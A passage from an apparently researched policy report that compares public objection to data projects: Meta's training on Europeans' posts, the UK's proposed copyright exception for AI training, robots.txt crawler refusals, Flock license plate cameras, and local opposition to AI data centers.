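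2. **The single patient record will survive objections if GPs lose the power to refuse.** This applies if Parliament passes the Health Bill with the duty on practices to supply records, and the penalties for refusing, intact. Ministers may then make concessions, as Australia's did, but they will not suspend the collection of GP records for six months or more because of objections in its first two years. This is the riskiest of the four predictions. The record will have no dependent users at the start, and only My Health Record shows a project surviving in that position.
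3. **Hospitals will not abandon the Federated Data Platform over mistrust.** Of the 139 trusts using it in June 2026, no more than 14 will have left by March 2029 without a replacement already running, even if there is another revelation about Palantir. A larger exodus would mean that dependence protects a project less than it seems to.
4. **Purpose will matter more than profit.** In a survey that assigns descriptions at random, changing the purpose from drug safety to insurance pricing, with the same company using the same records, will lower average acceptance at least three times as much as replacing a public regulator with a drug company. If the two effects are similar in size, commercial gain deserves more weight as a cause of objection than the Ipsos MORI results suggest.

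## Two disputes over data for training AI models

Developers of frontier models take much of their training data from the internet, where people published it for other people to read. In 2024 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would train its models on Europeans' public posts. Later that year the British government proposed to let developers train on copyrighted work without asking permission. Both plans offered an opt-out and met organized opposition. Meta began training about a year late, while the British plan has stalled. The seven-project comparison did not use either case to produce its list of factors, so together they are a small test of that list.

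### Meta's notice and the pause

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) supervises Meta on behalf of the European Union because the company's European headquarters is in Dublin. Meta told the DPC of its plan in March 2024 and notified users in late May. From June 26, it would use adults' public posts to train AI models unless they filled in an objection form.

The Vienna-based privacy group noyb, led by the lawyer Max Schrems, filed complaints in 11 countries on June 6 against Meta's plan to use personal data for AI. According to The Decoder's *Meta's 'legitimate interest' use of personal data for AI challenged*, noyb argued that the plan covered posts, images and online tracking data, all for an undefined "AI technology". Meta paused the plan about a week later and called the outcome a "step backwards for European innovation", according to GRIP's *Meta pauses AI development plans in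 Europe after privacy complaints*.

It is unclear how much noyb contributed to the pause. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) attributes it to concerns the regulator itself had raised with Meta, and does not mention noyb's complaints. noyb had asked national regulators to use emergency powers, but Austria's regulator refused in August and passed the case to Ireland (noyb, *C081-06 Meta Platforms Ireland Limited*). The complaints may still have made it easier for the DPC to insist on the pause.

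### The legal test

The GDPR requires a legal ground for any use of personal data. Consent is one, but Meta relied on another, called *legitimate interest*, which has a three-step test:

1. *Purpose.* The company must have a genuine and lawful interest, which can be a commercial one.
2. *Necessity.* No less intrusive method would serve that interest reasonably well.
3. *Balance.* The rights and interests of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's. What they could reasonably expect counts here, and so do any safeguards.

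People can object to a use that rests on this ground, which is why Meta offered a form.

In September 2024 the DPC asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, how the GDPR applies to AI models. The board's opinion that December gave regulators general criteria for judging such cases. When Meta announced in April 2025 that it would go ahead, it claimed the board had "affirmed" the legality of its original approach, Fortune (2025) reported. This was an overstatement, since the board had not ruled on Meta's plan. Meta also promised to leave out private messages and honor every objection, and pointed out that Google and OpenAI had already trained on Europeans' data.

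Critics attacked the second and third steps. The Norwegian Consumer Council (2025) complained that Meta had not published a full balancing test, which made it hard for users to dispute the result. Schrems argued that the plan was unnecessary because consent from a tenth of Meta's about 400 million European users would be "clearly sufficient" for learning European languages, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta served with 'cease and desist' notice for using Europeans' data*.

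Forty million people would probably be plenty for German or French. Schrems's argument is weaker for small languages. If one in ten agreed in a country with 300,000 users, that would leave 30,000 people, and they might not write like everyone else.

A German consumer association sent Meta a warning on April 30, 2025, and applied for a court injunction on May 12, according to heise online's *Urgent decision*. The Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused on May 23. According to Digital Policy Alert's summary, the court followed the three steps and found that Meta had a legitimate purpose, that it needed large volumes of data, and that its interests prevailed once the safeguards were considered. The court also rejected a claim under the Digital Markets Act, which limits how the largest platforms may combine personal data.

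The court had 11 days to rule and gave only a preliminary view, so its ruling carries less authority than a judgment after a full trial. It was still enough for Meta to begin training on May 27. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) described the court's reasons as a reference point for any company that wants to train AI on customers' data.

### What objecting achieved

The delay led to better terms. According to the DPC, Meta gave users longer notice, made the objection form easier to use, and made sure it worked inside the apps and in every European country. These changes suggest the 2024 form had fallen short on each point. Meta also updated its filters and de-identification measures, and agreed to report on how well the safeguards worked.

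People could keep their own public posts out of training by objecting in time or by making the posts private. Neither step covered what others had posted about them, including photographs, as CoinGeek noted when the complaints began. Objections made after May 27 did not apply to models Meta had already trained. The DPC did not say how many people had objected.

Most decisions since then have favored the companies. The DPC ruled on one of noyb's complaints on March 16, 2026, and noyb lists that case as "Lost". Two days later a court in Rome annulled the €15 million fine that Italy's regulator had imposed on OpenAI, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). Meta changed its project and continued it, and other companies had followed by 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Meta, LinkedIn Capitalize on Legal Window to Mine EU User Data* (2025) reported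 that LinkedIn was among those training on Europeans' data with an opt-out.

### The British exception

In British law, a developer who copies a novel in order to train a model needs a license unless an exception to copyright applies. One exception covers *data mining*, the automated analysis of large collections, but only for non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government proposed a broader one for any purpose, including commercial AI. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out how it would have worked:

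- The developer needed lawful access to the work, such as through a public web page or a paid subscription.
- Owners could switch the exception off for their work by reserving their rights in a form that software can read.
- The exception covered copying for analysis only. Developers would still have needed permission to make the works themselves available to the public.

The European Union had adopted a very similar exception in 2019, before generative AI was a commercial product.

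Creators objected to the principle, because copyright normally requires users to ask permission first, and to the work of reserving their rights. A photographer might reserve the rights on her own website, but her pictures also appear on the sites of magazines, clients and strangers who copied them. She would have to find every copy and persuade each site's owner to add the reservation. The Creators' Rights Alliance, an umbrella group, called this "impossible" for people with many works.

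Several AI developers opposed the plan for the opposite reason. They expected opting out to become so easy and common that too little material would remain, and they wanted an exception with no opt-out. OpenAI warned that every new training run would require lawyers to check for newly reserved rights. Google supported a modified version, and some members of the trade body Tech UK considered the proposal the minimum Britain needed to do to stay competitive.

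Officials could not predict which side was right about how many owners would opt out. If many did, developers would still need licenses for most valuable work and little would change. If few did, the result would resemble an exception with no opt-out, and creators trying to sell licenses would be "competing with free". The opt-out was meant as a compromise, but either way one side would get almost nothing from it.

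### The campaign and the House of Lords

The consultation ran for ten weeks and drew 11,520 responses. Only 3 percent backed the government's preferred option, while 81 percent wanted a law requiring licenses in all cases and 10 percent wanted no change.

These numbers do not measure public opinion, because people chose whether to respond, most responses reflected the views of creators and rights holders, and many repeated template letters, each counted separately. They are better evidence of how well the creative industries could organize. Unions, publishers, record labels and collecting societies already had members to mobilize, and those members had income at stake.

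The critics also included Elton John, Paul McCartney and many well-known authors, according to Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the House of Commons culture committee. She named them in an interview with ALCS, a society that collects payments for writers (*If authors can't make a living, we will all be poorer*, 2026). On the day the consultation closed, more than 1,000 musicians released an album with no music on it, recorded in empty studios.

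The fight in Parliament was over a different bill, the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which dealt with other uses of data but which the government needed to pass. In the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber, the film director Beeban Kidron led support for an amendment that would have made developers disclose the copyrighted works they used. The Commons removed the requirement, and the Lords repeatedly put a version of it back. According to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026), the dispute ended when the Lords gave up the requirement and the government agreed in return to publish an economic assessment and a report on copyright and AI by March 18, 2026.

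The Lords lost on disclosure, but the deadline made the government publicly examine its own case. Officials reported "limited and uncertain evidence" on how copyright affects AI in Britain, and were not confident that a new exception would bring much investment. On March 18 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, announced that the government "no longer has a preferred option", according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* (2026).

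### The position at the end of 2026

The law has not changed, so creators have kept their rights but gained no new means of enforcing them. Phelan again asked for a legal duty to disclose training data in a petition to Parliament, *Protect creators' rights*. The government replied in August 2026 that it was reviewing how creators can control their work online, and would not change copyright law unless confident that the changes were workable. In an October letter to the creative industries minister (House of Commons, 2026), Dinenage asked which minister was now responsible for AI and copyright, and when the government would launch the consultation it had promised for that summer on AI imitations of people's voices and faces.

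Australia's experience shows that the proposal could return. The Australian government ruled out a data mining exception in October 2025, and in July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described training without the artist's control as "theft". By October the government was considering a leaked opt-out plan, according to IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026). The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), which represents rights holders, wrote to Albanese in November objecting to other ideas under consideration, including statutory licensing, which would let developers use works without the owners' permission if they paid a fee set under the law. The government had not published a bill.

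### Why Meta went ahead and the British government did not

The most important difference was that delay favored Meta in one dispute and the creators in the other. Meta relied on a law already in force, so it could train unless a regulator or court stopped it. The British government wanted to change the law, so developers in Britain would still need licenses unless Parliament agreed.

The opponents also had different powers. Facebook had many users, but they were scattered, and no organization could withhold their posts from Meta, which already had them. noyb and the consumer associations could only ask officials and judges to intervene. British creators could appeal to a chamber of Parliament with the power to delay a bill that ministers needed.

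Both outcomes fit the pattern in the earlier cases, where projects stopped only when they had no dependent users and faced a gatekeeper able to refuse. Nobody yet relied on the British exception or on a model trained on Europeans' posts. The Lords could refuse to pass the government's bill. The DPC could have remained an obstacle to Meta but was satisfied with changes. The fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because an observer in May 2025 would have had good reason to list the Cologne court as a gatekeeper too.

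Meta's opponents were resisting a working plan to train models on particular data, while the British government's opponents were resisting only a proposal, so Parliament did not withdraw any authority it had granted, and no training stopped. Large developers told the consultation that they trained their main models outside the UK, usually in the United States. Because copyright law applies where the copying happens, a British novelist whose book a company copies in California must rely on American law, and American courts have not settled whether such training is legal.

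British copyright law might apply to models trained abroad when companies bring them into the country. The photo agency Getty Images tested this by suing Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. The High Court held that a model trained abroad could in principle be an infringing copy, but only if it contained copies of the works. It found no evidence that Stable Diffusion did. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reported that Getty was taking the case to the Court of Appeal. The government decided not to extend the law to models trained abroad, partly because developers might withdraw them from Britain.

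Meta could not have escaped European law by moving its computers abroad, because the GDPR covers the activities of a company's European establishment wherever the processing takes place. Europeans' posts therefore had better legal protection against training abroad than British novels did, but regulators and the Cologne court accepted the training anyway. The Startup Coalition, a British lobby group, told the government that developers would train on British data "whether UK rightsholders have opted-out or not". The group had a commercial interest in that argument, but it was right that Britain alone could not stop them.

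### Websites that turn crawlers away

Website owners can refuse to let AI companies collect their pages, even without legislation. The companies collect pages with *crawlers*, programs that visit sites and copy what they find. A site can post a text file called robots.txt that lists which crawlers may read which pages. OpenAI, for example, uses GPTBot to gather training data and OAI-SearchBot for its search product, so a newspaper can refuse the first and allow the second. The file is only a request, so blocking a crawler outright requires a firewall or a similar service.

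The number of sites that refuse depends heavily on which sites researchers count. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) collects several measurements, and *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) adds one for young software and finance companies.

| Sites measured | Share that refuse |
|---|---|
| Reputable news sites with a robots.txt file | 60.0% refuse at least one AI crawler |
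| Misinformation sites | 9.1% refuse at least one AI crawler |
| The 2,000 sites supplying the most text to three training collections | 26.5% have restrictive rules |
| A random sample of sites from the same collections | 3.4% have restrictive rules |
| The million most popular sites | 10.6% refuse GPTBot completely |
| 569 startups' sites, October 2026 | 3.2% refuse at least one AI training crawler |

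The studies used different dates and definitions, but the gaps are too large for those differences to explain them all. Sites whose text is valuable refuse more often. Startups want people to find them, and 82 percent of their sites did not name any AI crawler. Mehri and colleagues sell a service that measures companies' visibility in AI answers, but they published their method and drew their sample at random. Because news sites refuse more often than misinformation sites, a developer who respects every refusal loses a larger share of the reliable reporting than of the misinformation.

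Several studies have estimated how much data the refusals remove. According to *terms.txt* (2026), restrictions on AI crawlers covered almost none of the text in major training collections in April 2023. A year later they covered more than 5 percent, and more than a quarter of the text from the best-maintained sites. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) reports that FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, shrank by 8 percent when researchers removed every site that refused AI crawlers as of January 2025.

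Images may be more affected. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examines a scraped collection of images with captions. Of 11.6 million samples from the collection's 50 largest sources, 47 percent came from sites that fully blocked GPTBot by name. Only 0.6 percent came from sites that blocked every crawler, so the owners were mostly refusing particular companies rather than search engines in general. Fifty large sources can't represent the whole web, though, and a few big image hosts could account for most of the result.

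A refusal also has no effect on existing copies. Common Crawl, a nonprofit whose archive many developers use, checks robots.txt when it collects a page. If it copied a blog in 2015 and the blogger refused crawlers in 2023, the 2015 copy stays in the archive. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open Swiss model whose developers checked which sites now refuse AI crawlers and deleted those sites' pages from every crawl back to 2013. Many British rights holders wanted this remedy, and OpenAI called it unworkable. Apertus shows that a developer can do it at least once, but not that a company could afford to repeat it for every new model.

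Evidence is mixed on whether crawlers obey robots.txt. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) cites research in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl followed the rules as written. Mehri and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which researchers put different robots.txt files on their own servers and found that compliance varied by type of bot and fell as the rules became stricter. Site owners can therefore expect the best-known training crawlers to respect a refusal, but cannot expect this of every bot.

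The robots.txt file also belongs to the site's operator, who often did not write the site's content. Reddit has agreements that let Google and OpenAI train on users' posts, and users accept terms of service that allow this. A user who objects cannot edit Reddit's robots.txt file and, much like a Facebook user in Europe, can refuse only in the ways the platform provides.

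## Police and home camera networks that lost customers and partners

Flock Safety, an Atlanta company, sells license plate cameras to police departments, shops and homeowners' associations. American drivers have no form to opt out of the police cameras, unlike European Facebook users, who could fill one in to keep their posts out of Meta's models. Police were already using the cameras every day, mostly lawfully, when objections spread in 2025. By December 2026 more than 280 police agencies had canceled or declined to renew their contracts, according to Focal News' *Flock Safety cuts 391 jobs* (2026). Ring, Amazon's home camera business, had also dropped a plan to connect its customers with Flock's police network.

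The popular account of objections stopping a lawful, working system fits a cancellation like this in a single town, but it doesn't describe the company as a whole well, because most of Flock's customers stayed.

### How a passing car becomes a searchable record

A Flock camera photographs the back of each passing vehicle. Software reads the plate and notes the make, model, color and details such as bumper stickers or scratches. The system alerts officers if the plate is on a list of stolen or wanted vehicles. It also stores the record, with the time and place, for later searches, which officers typically make without a warrant (Cox, 2026, *Flock to Layoff More Than a Quarter of Staff*).

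An officer can search without a plate number. Suppose a witness to a burglary remembers only a green pickup with a ladder in the back. The officer can look for similar trucks recorded near the house that night, find a likely plate, and see where else that truck has been.

Departments can also contribute their records to a national database and search those of other departments. Cox describes this database as one of Flock's main attractions for police and its most controversial feature. Flock told *The Washington Post* in August 2026 that it had more than 120,000 cameras in over 6,000 communities, recording about 20 billion scans a month, according to the campaign group Young Americans for Liberty. That is roughly 70 scans a month for every registered vehicle in the country. SlashGear's *Cities Are Fighting Back Against The Law-Breaking Flock License Plate Cameras* reports that one Virginia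 man learned that cameras had tracked him 526 times in four months.

### Searches that towns had not expected

In 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that local officers were searching Flock's camera network on behalf of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants. It also reported that a Texas officer had searched cameras nationwide for a woman who had given herself an abortion. ICE could benefit from a town's cameras without a contract with the town if an officer somewhere would run the search.

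The American Civil Liberties Union's campaign page *Fight Creepy ALPR Cameras* reports that Denver's license plate reader logs contained more than 1,400 searches for ICE since June 2024. In Pflugerville, Texas, a records request showed that over 400 agencies had used the city's system, although only 83 had authorization.

Flock made matters worse by denying that it had any federal contracts. It then admitted to running a "pilot program" with two federal agencies, Customs and Border Protection and Homeland Security Investigations, and paused it in August 2025. The Institute for Justice's *Public Interest Law Firm Responds to Flock Safety Pausing Federal Access* (2025) argued that the pause would do little because it did not stop local officers from searching on a federal agent's behalf.

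The cameras were generally lawful, since American police may photograph license plates on public roads, but some of the data sharing was illegal. In August 2025, an audit by Illinois's secretary of state found that Flock had broken state law by giving federal border agents access to Illinois data. SlashGear wrote that Flock was "found guilty" in at least one state, which makes this sort of finding sound like a criminal conviction. In California, the Marin County sheriff settled a lawsuit in 2022 by agreeing to stop sharing data outside the state. Whether tracking on this scale requires a warrant is a separate dispute, which the ACLU addressed in a brief to a federal appeals court in April 2026.

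Officers also used the system for personal reasons, some of them to follow spouses or former girlfriends. In Lufkin, Texas, an officer was indicted on 100 felony charges, according to a spokesman for the governor cited in *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (Smalley, 2026).

Flock called such abuse "unacceptable," as quoted by Common Dreams. It kept its national database running throughout, but added limits on searches and offered police chiefs software that looks for suspicious use. Its chief executive, Garrett Langley, said he supported state regulation. The company also argued that much of the backlash came from misunderstandings of the technology, according to TechSpot's *Flock is cutting more than a quarter of its workforce* (2026). Some critics may have misunderstood it, but the most damaging evidence came from the system's own search logs.

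### Ring's lost dogs and the canceled link

In October 2025, Ring announced that it planned to work with Flock to let police departments that used Flock ask Ring owners near a crime scene for video. Each owner would decide whether to send any.

Around the same time, Ring introduced Search Party, a feature for finding lost dogs. The dog's owner posts a photograph in Ring's app, and software looks for similar dogs in recordings from outdoor Ring cameras nearby. If it finds a possible match, the camera's owner gets an alert and can share the clip or ignore it. Ring switched the feature on by default for eligible cameras, so a neighbor who had never heard of Search Party could be taking part.

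Ring's Super Bowl commercial on February 8, 2026, showed its Search Party feature using cameras across a neighborhood to look for a missing dog. Many viewers thought the same cameras could as easily be used to look for a person. Ring replied that Search Party could not process people's biometric data. A separate Ring feature, Familiar Faces, does recognize people whom a camera's owner has labeled.

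Four days after the commercial, Ring and Flock called off their planned link. Ring said the link would have taken far more time and resources than expected, and the companies said they made the decision jointly. The link had never launched, so no customer's video had gone to Flock. Search Party continued, and police could still request video from Ring owners through Axon, another police supplier.

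The timing makes the backlash a likelier cause than the official reason, though the official reason may be true. Critics had attacked the partnership since October without result. The companies canceled the partnership but kept Search Party, the feature shown in the commercial. Nobody used the link yet, so canceling it took nothing away from customers, whereas withdrawing Search Party would have removed a working feature.

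### What the cameras do for the police

Police officials credit Flock with helping to solve crimes, and the company publishes examples, such as the recovery of a stolen $50,000 generator in Desert Hot Springs, California. Most of these accounts are plausible, since a camera that reads a stolen car's plate can lead officers straight to it.

The stories don't show how many crimes would have gone unsolved without the cameras. In 2024 Flock published a study crediting its technology with helping solve about 10 percent of reported crime in the United States. Flock employees did most of the research, and one of the academics who had overseen it later expressed concerns about it. Even an accurate count would be hard to interpret. Suppose a town's police consulted Flock in 60 of the crimes they solved in a year. If a witness or a phone record would have settled 50 of those anyway, the cameras account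 for ten.

The recent cancellations may allow a better test. If the cameras help police solve car thefts, police in towns that removed them should start solving fewer than police in similar towns that kept them. The comparison would need care, because towns that cancel may differ from their neighbors in other ways, including how much car theft they have.

The harms include false alerts. A Los Angeles audit alleged that police investigated 161 car owners in two months after Flock wrongly flagged their vehicles as stolen. The Institute for Justice, a nonprofit law firm that litigates against Flock, has documented at least 27 cases since 2018 in which officers stopped, detained or jailed innocent drivers after a plate reader's error, most of them involving Flock. That is a tiny number compared with billions of scans, but it includes only cases that came to light. If one scan in a million produced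 a false alert, there would be 20,000 false alerts a month.

### Contracts lost and contracts kept

In May 2026 the city council of El Cerrito, California, voted 3–2 not to renew its Flock contract, a decision the ACLU says will save $315,000 over three years. In October the town council of Cumberland, Rhode Island, voted 6–1 to support the mayor's cancellation of its contract. Other places kept their cameras. Athens County, Ohio, renewed its contract after a public meeting where opponents raised concerns, and Cleveland extended its contract for six months.

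Published totals of the losses vary because some count only votes and others count any kind of ending:

- Washington Examiner's *Flock sees controversial camera contracts canceled in 23 states* counted about 23 city councils that had voted against the cameras since the start of 2026, including some that rejected a proposal and so were never customers.
- Secure Justice, an Oakland group that opposes police surveillance, had recorded 214 cities and counties dropping Flock since 2021, 90 of them in August 2026 alone, according to TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026). Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* includes suspensions as well as cancellations.
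- The Institute for Justice counts governments that have canceled or not renewed contracts with any plate reader company since January 2025. Its total was over 100 in September, according to The Signal's *Growing number of cities getting rid of flock cameras* (2026), and Focal News' figure of more than 280 agencies in December also comes from the institute.

Flock had more than 5,000 police agencies as customers in early 2026, according to a summary of an NPR report in Stop Flock's *Why some cities are canceling Flock license plate reader contracts*. By those figures, it has lost about one agency in 18. This is a rough estimate because small towns may have let contracts lapse without anyone recording it, and Flock will have signed new customers in the meantime.

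Some of the losses are also less complete than they seem. The Los Angeles police announced in July that they would not renew with Flock because of a dispute over who owned the data, but they were still negotiating in September. Other cities replaced Flock with a competitor, though privacy experts quoted in *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening* (Diaz, 2026) say the competitors are no better. Those cities rejected a supplier, much as the British MPs who opposed Palantir did, but they still record drivers.

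After canceling their contracts, some police departments had to unplug or remove the cameras themselves because Flock ignored requests to take them down, according to *Flock Won't Take No For An Answer* (Hughes, 2026). Cambridge, Massachusetts, had its 16 cameras removed in October 2025. The next month, Flock technicians installed two new ones without the city's knowledge, on a work order that should have been canceled, and the city ended the contract.

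Even so, the backlash did more damage to Flock than a loss of 6 percent suggests. Investors valued the company at $8.4 billion in April 2026. Its staff will fall from about 1,600 to about 1,000 after voluntary departures in October and layoffs announced on December 2. Flock attributed the layoffs to slower growth (DiRienzo, 2026, *Flock lays off 28% of staff, announces anti-abuse camera tech*). Towns that decide not to buy cameras slow growth, but most counts of canceled contracts don't include them.

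### Why a council could stop the cameras

Individual drivers have almost no way to refuse. The law requires them to display a plate, the cameras record every car, and drivers can't cancel the service because the police department is the customer. Driving less or taking another road is hardly practical. Drivers can sue, but lawsuits are slow. The ACLU and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued San Jose over its plate readers in November 2025. Ring's customers can turn Search Party off, but people walking past their cameras cannot.

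A town council usually controls the police budget, and a Flock contract comes up for renewal on a known date, so opponents need to persuade only a majority of the council. In El Cerrito, three council votes were enough, and one changed vote would have kept the cameras.

Councils also respond to small numbers of residents. *Public Interest Law Firm Applauds Westchester County Village* (King, 2025) describes how Scarsdale, New York, a village of about 18,000 people, ended its contract with Flock after some 450 residents signed a petition against the company. That is about one resident in 40, close to the share of English patients who opted out of care.data, which was too small to stop that program. In Scarsdale, where the signers could ask an elected board for one decision, it was enough to remove the cameras.

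Councils also seem to have followed one another's example. By the ACLU's count, eight cities and counties in Minnesota dropped or refused Flock in August 2026. States acted only in the last few days of August, so their actions can't explain most of that month's cancellations nationwide. On August 28 Governor Greg Abbott of Texas barred state agencies from spending public money on Flock cameras, and on August 31 Florida's transportation department banned all plate readers from state highways. Both states have Republican governors, while many of the first cities to cancel were liberal college towns, according to Michigan Public (2026). Wilkins (2026) reports in *Flock Safety Hits Staff With Massive Layoffs* that voters in many places rejected plate readers in local referendums in November.

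El Cerrito's council has no power over cameras outside the city, so its residents still pass other cities' cameras, and any department on the national network can search those records. Members can leave the network one at a time, as inBloom's members did, but each pays for its own cameras, so a departure doesn't raise the cost for the rest.

These cancellations don't fit the pattern in the seven-project comparison, where no project stopped once people depended on it. Police officers used Flock every day, but hundreds of agencies lost it anyway. This happened partly because the officers who relied on the cameras answered to the councils and mayors who canceled them, and partly because police could return to older methods or buy from a competitor. English hospitals, by contrast, had no replacement ready for Palantir's platform. Daily use protects a system much less when the people who decide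 its future can do without it.

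## Local refusal of data centers for AI

AI companies train and run their models in data centers, which are warehouses of computers that need land, electricity and often water. In the United States, local officials control many of the approvals needed to build them. While canceling a Flock contract only removes some cameras, a town that refuses to rezone a field can block a building worth billions of dollars.

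### Who can refuse what

A large data center may need four kinds of approval:

- *Land.* Most sites need rezoning or a special permit. A planning commission usually advises, and an elected council or county board decides. Some places have no zoning at all, as Fortune (2026) noted, which leaves officials with less to refuse.
- *Water.* Many data centers cool their computers by evaporating water. A city that runs the local water system can decline to supply a site, especially one outside its limits.
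- *Electricity.* The local utility connects the site, and a state commission may have to approve the contract. These bodies seldom have a free choice. Arizona's commission pointed out that it has no say over what type of project a utility supplies, and that utilities must serve every customer in their area, according to KGUN 9.
- *Tax relief.* State legislatures often exempt computer equipment from sales tax, and towns may offer deals of their own. Refusing relief makes a project more expensive but doesn't forbid it.

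Officials can also take back an approval. *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (Gutierrez, 2026) describes how the aldermen of Peculiar, Missouri, voted 6–0 to rezone land for a data center, then six months later unanimously removed data centers from the town's zoning code. In Warrenton, Virginia, voters unseated all four council members who had approved an Amazon data center, and a court later ruled the permit illegal. In Saline, Michigan, however, construction of a $16 billion data center began weeks after residents voted against it (Fortune, 2026).

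### Project Blue in Tucson

Project Blue, near Tucson, Arizona, involved all four approvals. Beale Infrastructure, a developer backed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital, planned a campus on 290 acres of county land outside the city. City of Tucson's *Project Blue* put the first phase at $3.6 billion. In June 2025 the Pima County supervisors rezoned the land and agreed to sell it to the developers. Beale also wanted Tucson to annex the site and supply it with treated wastewater for cooling through an 18-mile pipeline.

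Beale offered 3,000 construction jobs, 180 permanent ones and $10 million a year for the city, according to Murphy. Beale did not name the company that would use the computers. A 2023 county document that reporters obtained named Amazon Web Services, but Amazon said it had no commitment to the project (New Project Media's *Tucson, AZ ends USD 3.6bn AWS-linked Project Blue, plans new regulations*). Opponents organized as No Desert Data Center. Kevin Dahl, a council member, wrote in *Position on Project Blue* that he objected to the project's water and energy use and its effect on the air, and that he did not believe the claim that it would be "water positive".

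On August 6, 2025, the council voted unanimously to end negotiations and drop the annexation. The local newsletter Tucson Agenda headlined its report *RIP Project Blue*. But 19 days later, Beale Infrastructure and the local utility, Tucson Electric Power, asked the state commission to approve an electricity contract (AZ Luminaria, 2025). Beale then announced a new design that cools the computers with air and a closed loop of recirculated water, so it no longer needed the city's water. Air cooling generally uses more electricity than evaporative cooling, but the contract stayed at 286 megawatts.

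The county supervisors accepted the new plan along with $15 million in community investments and a promise to match the electricity with renewable energy, according to AZBEX. In December the state commission approved the contract 4–1 (Axios, 2025, *Controversial Project Blue data center nears final OK from Pima County*). Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, appealed, arguing that the contract let the utility and Beale set rates between themselves, a power the state constitution gives to the commission. By July 2026 crews were on the site, and a Tucson recycling business stopped selling them water after a public backlash (Cree, 2026, *Tucson business halts water sales to Project Blue contractor*). Beale now aims to finish in 2028 (Kunichoff, 2026, *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply*).

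Tucson's refusal removed nearly all of Project Blue's water use, which was the city's only leverage over the project. By the definitions used for the data projects, Project Blue changed and continued. The case also shows a limit of the gatekeeper factor, since a refusal stops a project only if the project needs what the gatekeeper controls.

### How many projects opponents have stopped

Three organizations publish the most quoted counts of data center projects canceled or delayed after local opposition. Heatmap, an energy news site, counts cancellations it finds in press reports, public records and company announcements. Data Center Watch, which belongs to the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, also counts delays. Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct, produced Gutierrez's study and counts projects that opposition has canceled or stalled.

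| Tracker | What it counts | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | Cancellations | 25 | At least 20 in the first quarter ($41.7 billion) |
| Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | At least 48 ($156 billion) | At least 75 in the first quarter ($130 billion), 45 in the second ($68 billion) |
| Relae | Stopped, by quarter | 7 in the third quarter | 16 in the third quarter ($64 billion) |

The 2026 figures come from Heatmap's *Local Opposition to Data Centers Explodes in 2026* (2026), Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) and Johnson's *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (2026). The first two cover the same three months, and delays probably account for most of the gap between 20 and 75. Project Blue, which is on Gutierrez's list of 46 stopped or stalled projects, shows how little a delay can mean.

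Protests do not always cause the cancellations that follow them. In Wake County, North Carolina, a developer dropped a 250-megawatt project after months of protests by residents, but blamed changes to zoning rules (Fortune, 2026). Project Jarvis, a one-gigawatt proposal in Florida, was the largest cancellation Heatmap recorded in the quarter. Its developers lost a planning vote in October 2025 but withdrew only in February, after the governor had proposed regulating AI.

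The trackers are not independent. Gutierrez used Data Center Watch as a source and gives the same totals as Heatmap for 2024 and 2025 (six and 25). With the 20 or more he adds for 2026, his totals come to over 50 projects, more than the 46 he studied. Most of the dollar values come from developers' announcements, and some are missing. Amazon's Warrenton project is counted at $39 million, the price of the land alone.

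Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, reports that data centers in the largest markets had a total capacity of 10.9 gigawatts in the first half of 2026, of which only 1.4 percent was vacant. Heatmap's cancellations in a single quarter came to at least 3.5 gigawatts, about a third of that total. This comparison overstates the loss, because developers propose more than they build and a campus can take years to reach full size. Data Center Watch's 45 projects made up more than half of the large ones it began tracking that quarter, but a group that studies opposition is more likely to notice disputed projects.

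Local opposition is only one cause of delay. In February 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate found that up to 11 gigawatts of data center capacity due that year showed no sign of construction, and it blamed shortages of power and grid equipment as well as local resistance (Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026)). SemiAnalysis, which tracks individual sites, found serious delays at some but others on schedule, and it disputes the popular claim that half of the year's American capacity is late.

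### Moratoriums and the November votes

State legislators filed more than 300 bills on data centers in the first six weeks of 2026, and proposed statewide moratoriums in 14 states. Maine came within one House vote of passing a moratorium. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, later started the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale centers, the largest kind. Cleveland also adopted a temporary pause (Data Center Watch, *Briefing 09/24/2026*, 2026). In September, the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, the heart of the world's largest cluster of data centers, voted to pause new applications, according to the trade publication DCD.

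On November 3, voters sided against data centers on 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). They approved 27 restrictions, including five complete bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. They rejected 13 measures that favored data centers, four of which would have rezoned land in Wilmington, Ohio. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for large developments. Nine of the 41 measures were non-binding and 21 were in Ohio, so the results are weaker evidence of national opinion than the total suggests. Measures also tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organized. Still, AFP's *'We're not for sale'* (2026) described opposition that crossed party lines.

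### What people object to

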